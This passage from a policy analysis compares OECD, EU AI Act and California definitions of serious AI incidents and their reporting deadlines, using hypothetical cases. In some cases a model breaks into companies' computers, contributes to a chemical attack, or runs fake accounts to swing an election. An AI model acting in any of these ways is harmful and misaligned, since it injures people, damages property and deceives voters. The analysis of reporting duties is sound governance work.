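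### The OECD's three levels

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 that are close to the EU's but have more levels. An AI incident involves harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves a death or a serious form of one of the other harms. Unlike the EU, the OECD counts a violation of rights as a serious incident only if the violation is serious.

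An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. The AI Act's definition has no separate category for disasters, so an accident that kills one person and an attack that kills 6,000 both count as serious incidents.

The OECD's test depends on where the harm happens. Sixty people with nerve agent poisoning could overwhelm a town with one small hospital but probably not Paris. A cyberattack on a poor region could be a disaster even if it did far less than $1 billion in damage, so the test corrects the dollar limit's bias against poorer places. But a developer assessing a model before release doesn't know which town an attacker will choose, so the test is easier to apply after an event than before one.

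### The example attacks under the EU definition

The chemical attack becomes a serious incident with the first of its 60 deaths, if the model's help contributed to it. The definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. A developer's objection that the model answered a question and did not malfunction would therefore be weak. Under the Code, the first report would be due within ten days.

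The cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property also qualifies, as would a much smaller one. The developer has 15 days to report property damage, but a model that breaks into several companies' computers has very likely caused a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five. If the attack also left a power company's control systems beyond repair, the developer would have two days.

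| Event | Kind of harm in the EU | First report under the Code | California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths, no damage | Death | 10 days | Met |
| No deaths, $1.2 billion of property damage | Property, and very likely a cybersecurity breach | 5 days, or 15 if only the property counts | Met |
| 45 deaths, $900 million of property damage | Death and property | 10 days | Not met |
| No deaths, £1.9 billion of lost output, as at Jaguar Land Rover | Possibly a cybersecurity breach | 5 days, if it counts | Probably not met |

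The third event causes no difficulty in the EU, but the last one does. If an AI model had carried out the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the developer could argue that lost output isn't harm to property, that a car factory isn't critical infrastructure, and that production resumed. The EU's definition has no dollar threshold, but the word "property" raises the same dispute over lost income as in California.

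A threshold of one death also makes causation matter more. Suppose millions of people ask a chatbot about their health and one of them dies after following bad advice. That person might have died anyway, as in the case at Düsseldorf's university hospital. In California, one doubtful death will rarely decide whether an event passes 50 casualties, but in the EU it can decide whether there is a serious incident. A developer with very many users could face many such cases every year.

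### Harms that neither deaths nor dollars measure

The EU's list covers some harms that would not count in California. If an AI system that screens job applications illegally rejects 40,000 people because of their ethnic origin, the rejections breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, even though nobody is physically injured and no property is damaged. If a cyberattack on a chemical plant poisons a river, the harm to the river counts even if the fish are nobody's property.

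Election interference is harder to classify. Suppose a model runs thousands of fake accounts and persuades enough voters to change the result of a national election. However many votes it changed, the campaign would probably be a serious incident only if it breached a legal obligation that protects fundamental rights, for example by misusing voters' personal data. The definition of systemic risk is broader because it includes harm to society as a whole. A developer may therefore have to assess the risk of such a campaign in advance but not have to report it as a serious incident if it happens.

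Because the categories are separate, legislators don't have to decide how many stolen votes are as bad as a death. The AI Office will still have to make such comparisons when several reports arrive in one week and it has too few staff to investigate them all. The Code's deadlines determine which report is due first, but they are little help in deciding which matters most.

An imprecise boundary is tolerable for a duty to report. An unnecessary report places little burden on a developer, and the Code's signatories accept that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

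The Commission could make the boundary clearer without combining the harms by setting a separate numerical limit for each kind. The EU already does this for accidents at chemical plants, with separate limits for deaths, damage and hours without electricity. It is hardest to set such a limit for violations of rights. A limit based on the number of people affected would work for the rejected job applicants, but it would count 1,000 people wrongly refused an interview the same as 1,000 people wrongly arrested.
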